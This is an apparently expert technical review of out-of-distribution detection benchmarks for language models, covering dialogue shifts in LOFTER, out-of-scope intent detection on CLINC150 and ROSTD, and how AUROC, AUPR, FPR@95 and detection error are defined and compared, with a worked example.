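The most convincing test is to change the training data and keep the test text fixed. A benchmark can train one model with EMEA and another without it, using the same total amount of data, and test both on the same held-out leaflets. A detector of unfamiliar text should give the leaflets higher scores with the model trained without EMEA. Length, formatting, repetition and translationese are identical in the two conditions, so they can't produce the difference by themselves. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with a model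 trained only on news commentary comes close to this design, because they knew that its training data contained no parliamentary proceedings. It lacks only a matching model trained on those proceedings. Training two models takes more work than downloading one, but bilingual models are small by current standards, and a benchmark needs to do this only once for each domain.

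## How is a shift built for dialogue models?

LOFTER creates its dialogue shifts by taking a chatbot tuned for one kind of conversation and giving it text from another. The chatbot is DialoGPT, which Microsoft released in 2019 after training it on Reddit discussions. Darrin and colleagues used a version trained further on MultiWOZ, which serves as the IN corpus. MultiWOZ consists of typed conversations about finding hotels, restaurants and trains, in which one person plays the customer and another plays the booking system.

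Darrin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes the model a specialist, so it is clear what lies outside its expertise. That is fair for bookings, but a model pretrained on Reddit has already seen a lot of small talk. "Out of distribution" here means outside the fine-tuning data, which is a weaker claim than LOFTER's claim that Catalan is out of distribution for a Spanish model.

### The corpora

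Most of the shifted text comes from SILICONE. *Hierarchical Pre-training for Sequence Labelling in Spoken Dialog* (Chapuis, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) introduced this collection for a different purpose, testing classifiers that label each utterance with an emotion or a dialogue act. A dialogue act is the utterance's function in the conversation, such as a question or an acknowledgement.

| Corpus | Contents | Samples in LOFTER |
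|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | written conversations about daily life | 3,000 |
| MELD | scenes from the television comedy *Friends* | 1,109 |
| Switchboard (SwDA) | telephone calls between two people on a set topic | 3,000 |
| MRDA | 75 hours of meetings with over 50 speakers | 3,000 |
| IEMOCAP | actors in pairs, improvising or following a script | 805 |

LOFTER also includes a separate copy of DailyDialog from outside SILICONE, again with 3,000 samples.

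None of these corpora resembles a booking service. Darrin and colleagues call Switchboard goal-oriented, but its callers only discuss a topic and have no task to complete. SILICONE contains two corpora that would be closer to MultiWOZ. Oasis consists of calls to BT (the British telephone company) and operator services, and in MapTask one person describes a route for another to follow. Both appear in LOFTER's list of sample sizes but not in its per-corpus results. Results for Oasis would have been useful, because calls to a telephone company would make a good near shift for a booking agent.

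Judging by the sample sizes, each sample is probably a single utterance, with or without the turns before it. IEMOCAP has about 10,000 utterances in 151 conversations, or about 66 per conversation. If each of LOFTER's 805 samples is one utterance, together they equal about 12 conversations, and SILICONE's validation split has exactly 12. The sizes for MELD also fit the validation split much better than the test split.

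If MRDA follows the same pattern, its 3,000 samples come from at most six meetings, and possibly only two, since each meeting has about 1,500 utterances. Utterances from one meeting share speakers, a subject and a transcriber, so choosing other meetings could noticeably change the result, even with 3,000 samples.

### Results by corpus

The table gives the AUROC of five detectors. The last two columns show the share of MultiWOZ samples that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the OOD corpus.

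| OOD corpus | Rényi | Likelihood | MSP | Mahalanobis | Rényi projection | False alarms, Mahalanobis | False alarms, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, separate copy | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 61% | 81% |
| DailyDialog, SILICONE, emotion labels | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 21% | 42% |
| DailyDialog, SILICONE, act labels | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 21% | 42% |
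| MELD, sentiment labels | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 99% | 53% |
| MELD, emotion labels | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 99% | 53% |
| Switchboard | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 21% | 44% |
| MRDA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 21% | 42% |
| IEMOCAP | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 99% | 55% |

The Rényi projection does better than the detectors that use no reference set on every corpus except the separate copy of DailyDialog. On LOFTER's closely related languages, by contrast, the Rényi score that uses no reference set did better than the projection. Energy, which the table omits, stays between 0.62 and 0.70.

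Darrin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to dialogue shifts being smaller than language shifts. I think it may also arise because a chatbot can give a generic reply.

Unlike a translation, which has to follow its source, a reply such as "How can I help you today?" fits almost anything. Chapuis and colleagues call this the generic response problem. A booking model that answers office gossip with a standard greeting may assign high probability to every word, in which case a confidence score won't flag the input as unfamiliar. LOFTER has no measure of reply quality for dialogue comparable to BLEU for translation, so it can't show which corpora the model handles badly.

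At a strict threshold, the Mahalanobis distance works much better on some corpora than on others. To catch 95% of samples from MELD or IEMOCAP, it has to flag 99% of ordinary MultiWOZ samples. For Switchboard, MRDA and SILICONE's DailyDialog, it flags only 21%. The rate is the same for all three, which suggests that the same fifth of MultiWOZ causes the false alarms in each case. Thanks and goodbyes are plausible candidates, since they occur in any conversation.

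It is also unclear which vectors this detector used. Darrin and colleagues define it using the encoder's last layer, but DialoGPT has no separate encoder. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose a layer and decide which tokens to average.

### The same utterances under two names

The two SILICONE entries for DailyDialog contain the same utterances with different labels, and so do the two for MELD. Chapuis and colleagues list 102,000 utterances and the same numbers of training, validation and test conversations for each DailyDialog entry. They describe DailyDialog as a single corpus that annotators labelled for dialogue acts and emotions. Both MELD entries have 13,000 utterances and identical splits, and they describe sentiment and emotion as two types of annotation on one dataset.

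OOD detectors don't use these labels, so LOFTER runs the same test twice. Counting each pair once removes the projection's narrow lead over the Mahalanobis distance and leaves both at an average of 0.85. The repetition is also an accidental check on the experiment's noise. Across all the detectors, no AUROC differs by more than 0.01 between the two entries of a pair.

The results on the separate copy of DailyDialog are surprising. The projection falls from 0.91 on the SILICONE copy to 0.72 on this one, while the Rényi score rises from 0.81 to 0.87. Which of the two ranks higher in a benchmark could therefore depend on which copy it includes.

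Preprocessing is more likely than sampling to explain the gap of 0.19 between the two copies. One copy might use lower case throughout, put spaces around punctuation, or supply earlier turns with each utterance. The copies may also contain different samples of conversations, but chance is unlikely to produce so large a gap, because 3,000 utterances cover at least 380 conversations at DailyDialog's average of about eight utterances each.

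The version of the projection based on KL divergence gives less weight to improbable tokens than the Rényi version. The two score almost the same on the separate copy, at 0.70 and 0.72, but 0.61 and 0.91 on the SILICONE copy. Whatever makes the SILICONE copy so easy to detect therefore seems to affect mainly the tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Unusual formatting could do that, but so could other things. Running one set of utterances through both preprocessing pipelines would show how much of the gap is due to formatting.

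### Topic, transcription, length and context

Switchboard and MRDA differ from MultiWOZ in topic, but they are also transcripts of spontaneous speech, and people seldom write that way when typing to a booking service. For example, Chapuis and colleagues print part of a Switchboard call about cycling to work that includes "Uh, about forty-five, fifty minutes", the unfinished "Because it's just," and the complete utterances "Yeah," and "Oh, okay."

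The difference between spoken and written language is large enough to affect other models. Chapuis and colleagues compared an encoder trained on film subtitles with one that took its layers from BERT, a model trained on written text. Average accuracy on emotion and sentiment labels was 64.0% with subtitles and 61.1% with written text, but the gap on dialogue acts was only 0.3 points. They suggest hesitations, sentence length and vocabulary as possible reasons.

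The Mahalanobis distance does best on the two corpora of spontaneous speech and worst on the two with actors, which would make sense if it responds to hesitations and broken sentences. But it reaches 0.91 on DailyDialog, which is written, so these features can't be the whole explanation. Adding "uh" and a few false starts to MultiWOZ turns would test their effect. If the scores rise to Switchboard's level, the detector is responding to these features.

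Short turns limit what any detector can achieve, since a turn like "Yeah" could come from a meeting, a sitcom or a hotel booking. A detector could also use turn length as a shortcut, as it could with parliamentary speeches.

Missing context is a problem specific to dialogue. MultiWOZ turns normally follow other turns, and "the second one, please" makes sense only after a list of hotels. If the IN samples include their earlier turns and the OOD samples don't, a detector can separate the two by the missing context. One control is to compare MultiWOZ turns with and without their context. The AUROC should stay near 0.5, and a much higher value would mean that part of LOFTER's result could come from missing context.

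The cleanest way to isolate topic is to leave one subject out of the fine-tuning data. A researcher could train the model on every MultiWOZ conversation that doesn't mention trains, then use the train conversations as the OOD corpus. The same kind of people typed both sets under the same conditions, so style and formatting would barely differ. This would be a much harder test than Switchboard, and a more realistic one for a company whose customers ask for services it doesn't offer.

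### A stray turn and a foreign conversation

In a chat with a hotel-booking system, a single turn can be off-topic, or the whole conversation can be. For example, a customer might ask for a cheap hotel in the centre for two nights and, when the system asks which day, answer, "Did you see the match last night? What a finish!" In the next message the customer says Friday, for two people, and the booking continues. In the second case, someone might open the wrong chat window and write to a colleague about a broken printer, then about who ordered the toner.

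After the remark about football, the system should reply briefly and repeat its question. In the printer conversation, it should point out the mistake or stop replying. Abandoning the booking because of one remark would be worse than ignoring the remark.

They also look different to a detector. Take one that averages token vectors over the whole conversation and computes the Mahalanobis distance. Let the 60 tokens about the booking have average $\mu$, the centre of the IN data, and let the 10 tokens about football have average $\mu + d$. Then

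$$z = \frac{60\mu + 10(\mu + d)}{70} = \mu + \frac{d}{7}, \qquad \mathrm{MD}(z) = \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}{49}$$

On its own, the football remark would score $d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d$, 49 times as much. This is a simplification, since each token's vector also depends on the surrounding tokens. A threshold that easily catches the printer conversation can therefore miss the stray turn, and the longer the booking has gone on, the harder the turn is to detect.

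Scoring only the latest turn avoids this dilution, but the detector may then flag "Friday" or "the second one, please" in an ordinary booking, because these messages are odd by themselves. Comparing the latest turn's scores with and without the earlier turns might work better, because context should make "Friday" look normal but barely change the score of the football remark.

LOFTER labels whole corpora, so its results measure how well detectors recognize text from another corpus but provide little evidence about single stray turns. To test stray turns, a designer could insert single DailyDialog utterances into MultiWOZ conversations at random points and label each turn separately. The benchmark should also score the detector on the turn after each insertion. The football remark is still in the context when the customer says "Friday", and a detector that still flags the conversation would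 interrupt the booking after the customer has returned to it. According to *OodGAN* (Marek, Auvray and colleagues, 2021), Lee and Shalyminov used counterfeit out-of-domain turns within dialogues in 2019 to build a detector without real OOD data.

### Out-of-scope requests to intent classifiers

Before chatbots wrote their own replies, most dialogue systems first sorted each request into an intent, such as setting an alarm or checking the weather. A request that fits no intent is out of scope. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Neural sentence embedding using only in-domain sentences for out-of-domain sentence detection*, define the task by a closed set of domains $D$:

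$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{in-domain} & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to some } d \in D \\ \text{out-of-domain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

"Please record Game of Thrones" is thus out of domain for a system that handles only schedules and messages. This definition depends on what the system can do, whereas LOFTER classifies a sentence by the file it came from.

Ryu and colleagues tested Korean requests in eight supported domains, including car navigation and restaurant information, against 2,200 sentences from five others, such as finance and small talk. They trained a network to recognise the supported domains, then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and reconstructs the vectors the first one produces. A large reconstruction error marks a request as out of domain. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of out-of-domain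 requests wrongly accepted equals the share of supported requests wrongly rejected. Their method had an equal error rate of 7.02%, compared with 11.00% for the best method based on word frequencies. The word-frequency method did fairly well for such a simple one, and a similar baseline would be useful for LOFTER's dialogue shifts.

Two English datasets became common tests. The figures below follow Marek and colleagues, who call CLINC150 "OSQ".

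| | CLINC150 | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|
| Supported requests | 150 intents | 12 intents about alarms, reminders and weather |
| In-scope training examples | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| In-scope test examples | 4,500 | 8,000 |
| Out-of-scope test examples | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Resemblance to in-scope requests | close | deliberately low |

Paid workers wrote the examples in CLINC150 from the name of an intent. After a manual review, examples that didn't fit the intent were moved to the out-of-scope class. The in-scope and out-of-scope examples therefore share a style and much of their phrasing, which removes many of the shortcuts available in LOFTER. ROSTD is easier than CLINC150 because its out-of-scope examples share no patterns with its supported requests.

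Similar phrasing is what makes the task hard. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, give the example of a phone without Bluetooth whose owner says "Turn on the Bluetooth please". The classifier has seen many requests of the form "Turn on ... please" and may confidently choose a wrong intent. Their remedy is to train on artificial out-of-scope requests with an extra term in the loss:

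$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} - \alpha\, \mathbb E_{\hat x \sim \text{OOD}}\big[\mathcal H(P(y \mid \hat x))\big]$$

The first term rewards predicting the correct intent for normal requests. The second rewards high entropy on out-of-scope requests, so that the classifier spreads its probability over all the intents and its highest probability falls below the threshold.

Marek and colleagues tried to replicate this method on CLINC150 and got much worse results. AUROC fell from the published 95.4% to 88.8%, and false alarms at 95% recall rose from 25.0% to 36.5%. They blame the component that turns artificial vectors back into text. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 98.9% to 58.2%, but the two numbers may not be comparable. Only 18% of the test requests are out of scope, so the published 98.9% looks more like it was computed with *in-scope* requests as the positive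 class.

The paper's own generator, OodGAN, produces artificial requests directly as text. Compared with the paper's version of the earlier method, it reduced false alarms at 95% recall by about 28% on CLINC150 and about two thirds on ROSTD. The paper also reports the classifier's intent accuracy on normal requests, since training on artificial examples could reduce it.

Some of this carries over to models that write replies. Benchmark designers can collect normal and out-of-scope requests from the same people, have a person check each label, and report whether the detector harms service on normal requests. AUROC and false-alarm rates work unchanged. The entropy term transfers less well. Spreading probability over 150 intents is harmless because the system can then decline, but a generator that spreads probability over the whole vocabulary writes nonsense. It would make more sense to train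 the generator to write a short refusal.

CLINC150 and ROSTD also consist of single requests, so they can't test cases like the football remark. More recent work has moved towards whole conversations. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) applies large language models to discussions with several speakers, where a remark may not be meant for the system. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) combines the older approach with a language model and uses uncertainty to decide which requests the language model handles. This makes sense if most requests are easy, but it depends on the uncertainty being high for cases like the Bluetooth request, where a classifier tends to be overconfident.

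### What is out of distribution for a general-purpose assistant?

A general-purpose assistant raises the same problem as a multilingual translation model because it was trained on text about nearly every subject. Its training data covers recipes, football and printers, so a detector that flags text unlike the training data should accept all three.

A hotel company that uses such an assistant may still want it to discuss only hotels. The company, usually called the operator, states this scope in the instructions that the assistant receives before each conversation. The scope then sets the boundary, so a request for a pancake recipe falls outside it even though such requests are familiar from the training data. A booking request in a dialect that is rare in the training data is unfamiliar but still in scope, and a warning about the quality of the reply would be more useful than a refusal.

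The operator can also change the scope without retraining the model. If the hotel starts renting bicycles on Monday, a question about bicycles that was out of scope on Sunday is now in scope. Ryu and colleagues noted a version of this problem in earlier systems trained on out-of-domain examples, where developers had to recheck all those examples whenever they added a domain.

As with the translation model for tourists, a no-reference detector has no information about which requests the operator considers in scope. It needs the scope as a second input, so the score becomes $a(x, s)$, where $s$ is the operator's description of the scope. One option is to ask a language model whether request $x$ falls within $s$. Another is to keep a reference set of in-scope requests and add some about bicycles on Monday. The second option fits the detectors already in LOFTER, but someone has to write the examples,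 and a few dozen may not cover all the ways guests ask about bicycles.

A benchmark for this setting could pair each request with several scope descriptions and have people label every pair. The bicycle question would then appear once as a positive and once as a negative, with the same wording. A detector that receives only the request gives both copies the same score, so topic, length and formatting can't help it, and its AUROC on those pairs is 0.5.

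The labels would take more work than LOFTER's, and some would still be disputable. A guest's request for a pharmacy near the hotel is probably in scope even if the instructions never mention pharmacies, but a request for advice on which medicine to buy there probably isn't. Annotators will disagree about cases like these, so the benchmark should publish how often they disagreed and report results separately for the requests they agreed on.

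## What do AUROC, AUPR and false-positive rate at fixed recall each measure?

Benchmarks usually summarize anomaly scores with metrics built on three rates, all of which depend on the threshold for flagging an input. Recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, the false-positive rate is the share of IN inputs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD.

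AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. This area equals the probability used in earlier sections, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(a(x_{\text{out}}) > a(x_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(a(x_{\text{out}}) = a(x_{\text{in}})\big)$$

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. A common estimate is average precision, which ranks inputs from highest score to lowest and averages the precision at each OOD input. The false-positive rate at 95% recall, often written FPR@95, uses only one threshold, the highest one that catches at least 95% of the OOD inputs.

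### A worked example

Suppose a detector gives four IN inputs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD inputs the scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold one input at a time.

| Lowest score flagged | Corpus | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | OOD | 25% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | OOD | 50% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | IN | 50% | 25% | 0.67 |
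| 0.5 | OOD | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | OOD | 100% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | IN | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | IN | 100% | 75% | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | IN | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

There are 16 ways to pair an OOD input with an IN input. The OOD inputs at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all four IN inputs, and those at 0.5 and 0.4 score higher than three each, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. The precision values at the four OOD inputs are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.80, which average 0.89. With only four OOD inputs, reaching 95% recall requires catching all of them. A threshold low enough to catch the one at 0.4 also flags the IN input at 0.6, so the false-positive rate is 25%.

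Repeating every IN score ten times, as if normal traffic were ten times heavier, leaves the AUROC at 0.875 (140/160), and the detector still wrongly flags 25% of IN inputs (10 of 40). But ten IN inputs now score 0.6, higher than two of the OOD inputs, so the precision values become 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/14, and their average falls to 0.63.

AUROC measures how well the detector's scores rank OOD inputs above in-distribution inputs across all thresholds. FPR@95 measures the share of in-distribution inputs that are wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. AUPR measures the share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD, averaged over levels of recall, and it depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test set.

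An AUROC result needs a stated rule for handling tied scores. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) describes three ways to draw the ROC curve through ties: positives first, negatives first, or a straight line between the two. The choice matters for detectors that give many inputs the same score, as BLEU variance does whenever all the sampled translations agree. A detector that gives every input the same score gets an AUROC of 0.5 with the straight line and 1.0 with positives first.

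### How AUPR depends on the class mix

A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5 and an FPR@95 of about 95%, whatever the proportion of positives. Its AUPR roughly equals that proportion. In the worked example, the repetition lowers AUPR from 0.89 to 0.63, but it also lowers the random baseline from about 0.50 to about 0.09.

AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. Papers call it AUPR-OUT when OOD is the positive class. AUPR-IN treats normal inputs as positive, with the scores reversed, and measures how reliably the detector identifies them. In the example, AUPR-IN is 0.92. Repeating the IN scores raises it to 0.99 and lowers AUPR-OUT. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, because reversing both the scores and the labels leaves every comparison unchanged.

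*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports both AUPR-IN and AUPR-OUT, with the chance level beside each. In one test, a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* tags tweets. AUPR-IN is 0.98 against a chance level of 0.92, and AUPR-OUT is 0.41 against a chance level of 0.077. Although AUPR-OUT is the lower score, it is more than five times its chance level, while AUPR-IN is only 0.06 above its own. The AUROC for the same detector is 0.80.

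Another remedy is to fix the ratio of OOD to IN examples. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses one OOD example for every five IN examples in all its tests, so the chance level of AUPR is always about 0.17. LOFTER's ratio varies with the sizes of its corpora, so its AUPR on Afrikaans can't be compared directly with its AUPR on medical text.

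### Is AUROC misleading when OOD inputs are rare?

Many researchers prefer AUPR when one class is much rarer than the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate why with two small test sets, one with 10 positives and 10 negatives and the other with 5 positives and 15 negatives. Their example classifier has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% on both, so it occupies the same point on the ROC plot, but its precision falls from 0.60 on the first set to 0.33 on the second. The ROC plot doesn't show this drop, which anyone handling the flagged cases will notice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also consider AUROC less than ideal when the two classes have very different base rates.

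Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, argue that the reverse is true. They trace the advice to an aside by Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can look too optimistic on skewed data but didn't demonstrate it. Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers of fixed skill on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. As the class ratio changed, AUROC stayed constant and ranked the classifiers consistently, while AUPR changed drastically. At the same point on the same classifier's ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99.

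Their formula for precision explains why. If $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The ROC curve contains everything in this formula except the share $\pi$, so anyone who knows the expected share can calculate the precision at any threshold. But one can't remove the effect of $\pi$ from a published AUPR. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it, and rescaling between chance and 1. None of these worked, because the size of the effect depends on the shape of the curve.

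Precision-recall-gain curves are a more elaborate correction. They rescale precision and recall so that a random classifier scores zero whatever the mix of classes. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for predicting where species live, reports the area under these curves alongside AUROC. Its two best methods are nearly tied on AUROC but score 86.9% and 85.4% on the rescaled measure, and two weaker methods reverse their order. The correction is useful when prevalence varies widely between datasets, though Richardson and colleagues note that such approaches haven't been widely adopted.

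A more fundamental difference concerns which mistakes each metric penalises. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb E_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big], \qquad \text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb E_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the score of a random OOD input, and $F(t)$ is the share of all inputs that the detector flags at that threshold. Both formulas match the worked example if $F(t)$ includes the input at $t$ itself. The false-positive rates at the four OOD inputs are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. Their average is 0.125, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. Dividing these four rates by the flagged shares of 1/8, 2/8, 4/8 and 5/8 gives 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.4. Half the average of these results is 0.1125, so the AUPR is 1 − 0.1125 = 0.8875.

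Because $F(t)$ is small at high thresholds, a false alarm near the top of the list lowers AUPR more than one near the bottom. For example, four inputs ranked IN, OOD, IN, OOD from highest score to lowest give an AUROC of 0.25 and an average precision of 0.50. Swapping either the first two or the last two inputs raises the AUROC to 0.50, but average precision rises to 0.75 with the first swap and only 0.58 with the second.

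McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how the detector will be used, not on class imbalance. AUPR suits tasks where false alarms are the more serious error, such as choosing a few sentences for a translator to check by hand. It is a poor fit when missing an OOD input is more serious, because it gives the least weight to OOD inputs with low scores, which are the ones a detector misses. When the use is unknown, there's no reason to weight some mistakes more than others, so AUROC is suitable because it weights them equally.

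They also warn against using AUPR on mixed populations. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. Repeatedly choosing the change that most improved overall AUPR mainly helped the first group, and in a more realistic version it lowered the second group's AUROC. Choosing by AUROC helped both groups. On four real datasets, they found this bias toward the group with more positives where the groups' rates differed most, but results were mixed where the rates were closer. A detector serving several translation systems could have the same problem if one system receives far more foreign text than the others.

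Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that precision matters to people who handle flagged inputs, and their argument is strongest when the test set has the same mix as real traffic, which is rare in OOD benchmarks. LOFTER lists 1,630 Catalan sentences and 3,000 Spanish ones, so about a third of the test is Catalan, a much larger share than a Spanish system would be expected to receive. AUROC is therefore the better metric for comparing detectors on such a test, provided the benchmark also reports precision at a realistic OOD share.

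### Close AUROCs, different false-alarm rates

AUROC can still hide differences that matter in use. On LOFTER's German news and medical pair, Darrin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for the Rényi score and 0.89 for the Mahalanobis distance. Their false-positive rates at 95% recall are 82% and 39%. To catch nearly all the medical sentences, one detector would reject about four fifths of ordinary news and the other about two fifths. (The earlier doubt about the Rényi score's direction on this pair doesn't affect the comparison between the metrics.)

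This can happen because FPR@95 depends heavily on the OOD inputs with the lowest scores. Suppose a share $m$ of the OOD corpus looks exactly like normal text to the detector, while the rest scores above every IN input. The ambiguous sentences win half their comparisons, so the AUROC is $1 - m/2$. At 95% recall the detector may miss only 5% of the OOD corpus, all of it from the ambiguous part. It therefore accepts a share $0.05/m$ of the ambiguous sentences and the same share of IN inputs. For $m$ above 0.05,

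$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{m}{2}, \qquad \text{FPR@95} = 1 - \frac{0.05}{m}$$

With $m = 0.28$, these formulas give 0.86 and 82%, which match the Rényi results. The Mahalanobis results look more like a moderate overlap between the two corpora as a whole. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 would imply a false-positive rate of about 46%, fairly close to the reported 39%. An AUROC of 0.86 would imply 55%, far below the Rényi score's 82%. This is only one possible explanation, because two numbers can't establish the shape of a distribution, but histograms of the scores would show whether it is right.

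The formulas also show that FPR@95 is sensitive to bad labels. If 10% of an OOD corpus consists of sentences that could equally have come from the IN corpus, an otherwise perfect detector has an FPR@95 of 50%, although its AUROC is 0.95. Short sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Catalan have this effect, as do plain sentences in medicine leaflets. A high FPR@95 may therefore be due to the corpus as much as to the detector.

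The recall level does not have to be 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues use 95% for images but report the false-positive rate at 90% recall for text, where detection is harder. In the model above with 10% ambiguous sentences, lowering recall from 95% to 90% would reduce the false-positive rate from 50% to zero.

### Three versions of detection error

Detection error combines missed OOD inputs and false alarms in a single error rate, but papers define it differently. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, fix the true positive rate (TPR), another name for recall, at 95% and give both classes equal weight:

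$$P_e = 0.5\,(1-\text{TPR}) + 0.5\,\text{FPR} = 0.025 + 0.5\,\text{FPR}$$

This version contains the same information as FPR@95. It ranges from 2.5% for a perfect detector to 52.5% for the worst possible one. In one of their tests, which separates photographs from random noise, a simple confidence score has an error of 52.1%, which is worse than the 50% achieved by always giving the same answer, but its AUROC is 0.843.

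*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) instead define detection error as the minimum error over all thresholds. This minimum can't exceed 50%, because flagging every input gives an error of 50%. It measures the detector at its best threshold, which may be impossible to find in deployment.

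Darrin and colleagues define detection error as the probability of misclassification at a given recall, without stating the class weights. Their results suggest that they count every input equally, which means that the larger corpus has more influence:

$$\text{ERR} = \pi_{\text{in}}\,\text{FPR} + 0.05\,(1-\pi_{\text{in}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{in}}$ is the share of IN inputs. For Spanish and Catalan, the Rényi score has a false-positive rate of 0.41 and an error of 0.33. Equal weights would give only 0.23. Solving the equation for several detectors on this pair gives an IN share of about 0.79, compared with about 0.50 for German news and medical text. Errors on the two pairs are therefore not directly comparable, for the same reason that AUPRs aren't.

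### Which class is positive?

Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, and the choice changes what FPR@95 means. If OOD is the positive class, FPR@95 is the share of IN inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. If IN is the positive class, it is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of IN inputs. In the worked example, accepting all four IN inputs puts the threshold at 0.6, which also lets through two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is 50% with IN as the positive class. The same scores give 25% with OOD as the positive class.

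Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, while Liang and colleagues and the image benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) count IN inputs as positive. Both conventions remain in use. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts OOD inputs as positive, defining FPR@95 as the share of IN inputs misclassified as OOD, while *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) counts IN inputs as positive in its OOD tests.

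Some definitions mix the two. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts OOD as positive but measures the false-positive rate when the detector classifies 95% of IN data correctly. Taken literally, this definition always gives 5%, because the false positives are the remaining IN inputs. The paper presumably reports the share of OOD images misclassified as IN. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) specifies the positive class for AUPR but not for FPR@95.

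The RAINPROOF appendix reverses the definition of AUROC, so that the published 0.95 on language shifts would mean near-total failure. Its formula for the precision-recall curve also treats low scores as flagged, contrary to the paper's decision rule. The text describes FPR@95 as the share of positives caught at a fixed false-positive rate, but the formula fixes recall instead. The formula appears to match the tables, since the error column makes sense only if the false-positive rate applies to the larger IN corpus.

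Judging from the numbers, the labels AUPR-IN and AUPR-OUT also appear to be swapped. The clearest evidence is the result for the quality estimator COMET-QE on Spanish and Catalan. Its AUROC of 0.51 is almost exactly chance, so each AUPR should be near the share of its positive class. Spanish, the IN language, makes up 65% of the test set according to the listed corpus sizes, or 79% according to the error column. AUPR-IN should be roughly 0.65 to 0.79 and AUPR-OUT roughly 0.21 to 0.35, but the table lists 0.27 for AUPR-IN and 0.76 for AUPR-OUT.

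An AUPR can differ from its chance level even when the AUROC is 0.5, so this row doesn't prove that the labels are swapped. But Dutch and Afrikaans, where the OOD corpus is also the smaller one, show the same pattern. COMET-QE has an AUROC of 0.58 there, an AUPR-IN of 0.29 and an AUPR-OUT of 0.85. If the labels are swapped, the Rényi score's AUPR for detecting Catalan is 0.80, not the 0.97 in the AUPR-OUT column. That is still far above chance but leaves much more room for improvement.

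A benchmark can prevent this confusion by reporting the positive class, the direction of the score, the size of each corpus and the chance level of each AUPR. A small test case with known answers, such as the eight scores above, would also let other researchers check the evaluation code.

### Setting a threshold without OOD data

Setting a threshold for 95% recall requires a representative sample of OOD inputs, which a deployed system doesn't have. A threshold set on Catalan sentences, for example, might catch far more or far less than 95% of Portuguese ones. FPR@95 with OOD as the positive class is therefore useful for comparing detectors, but not for setting a deployed detector's threshold.

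The opposite convention has a practical advantage here, because choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of IN inputs requires only IN data. Liang and colleagues still used OOD data to tune their detector's two other settings, holding out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset.

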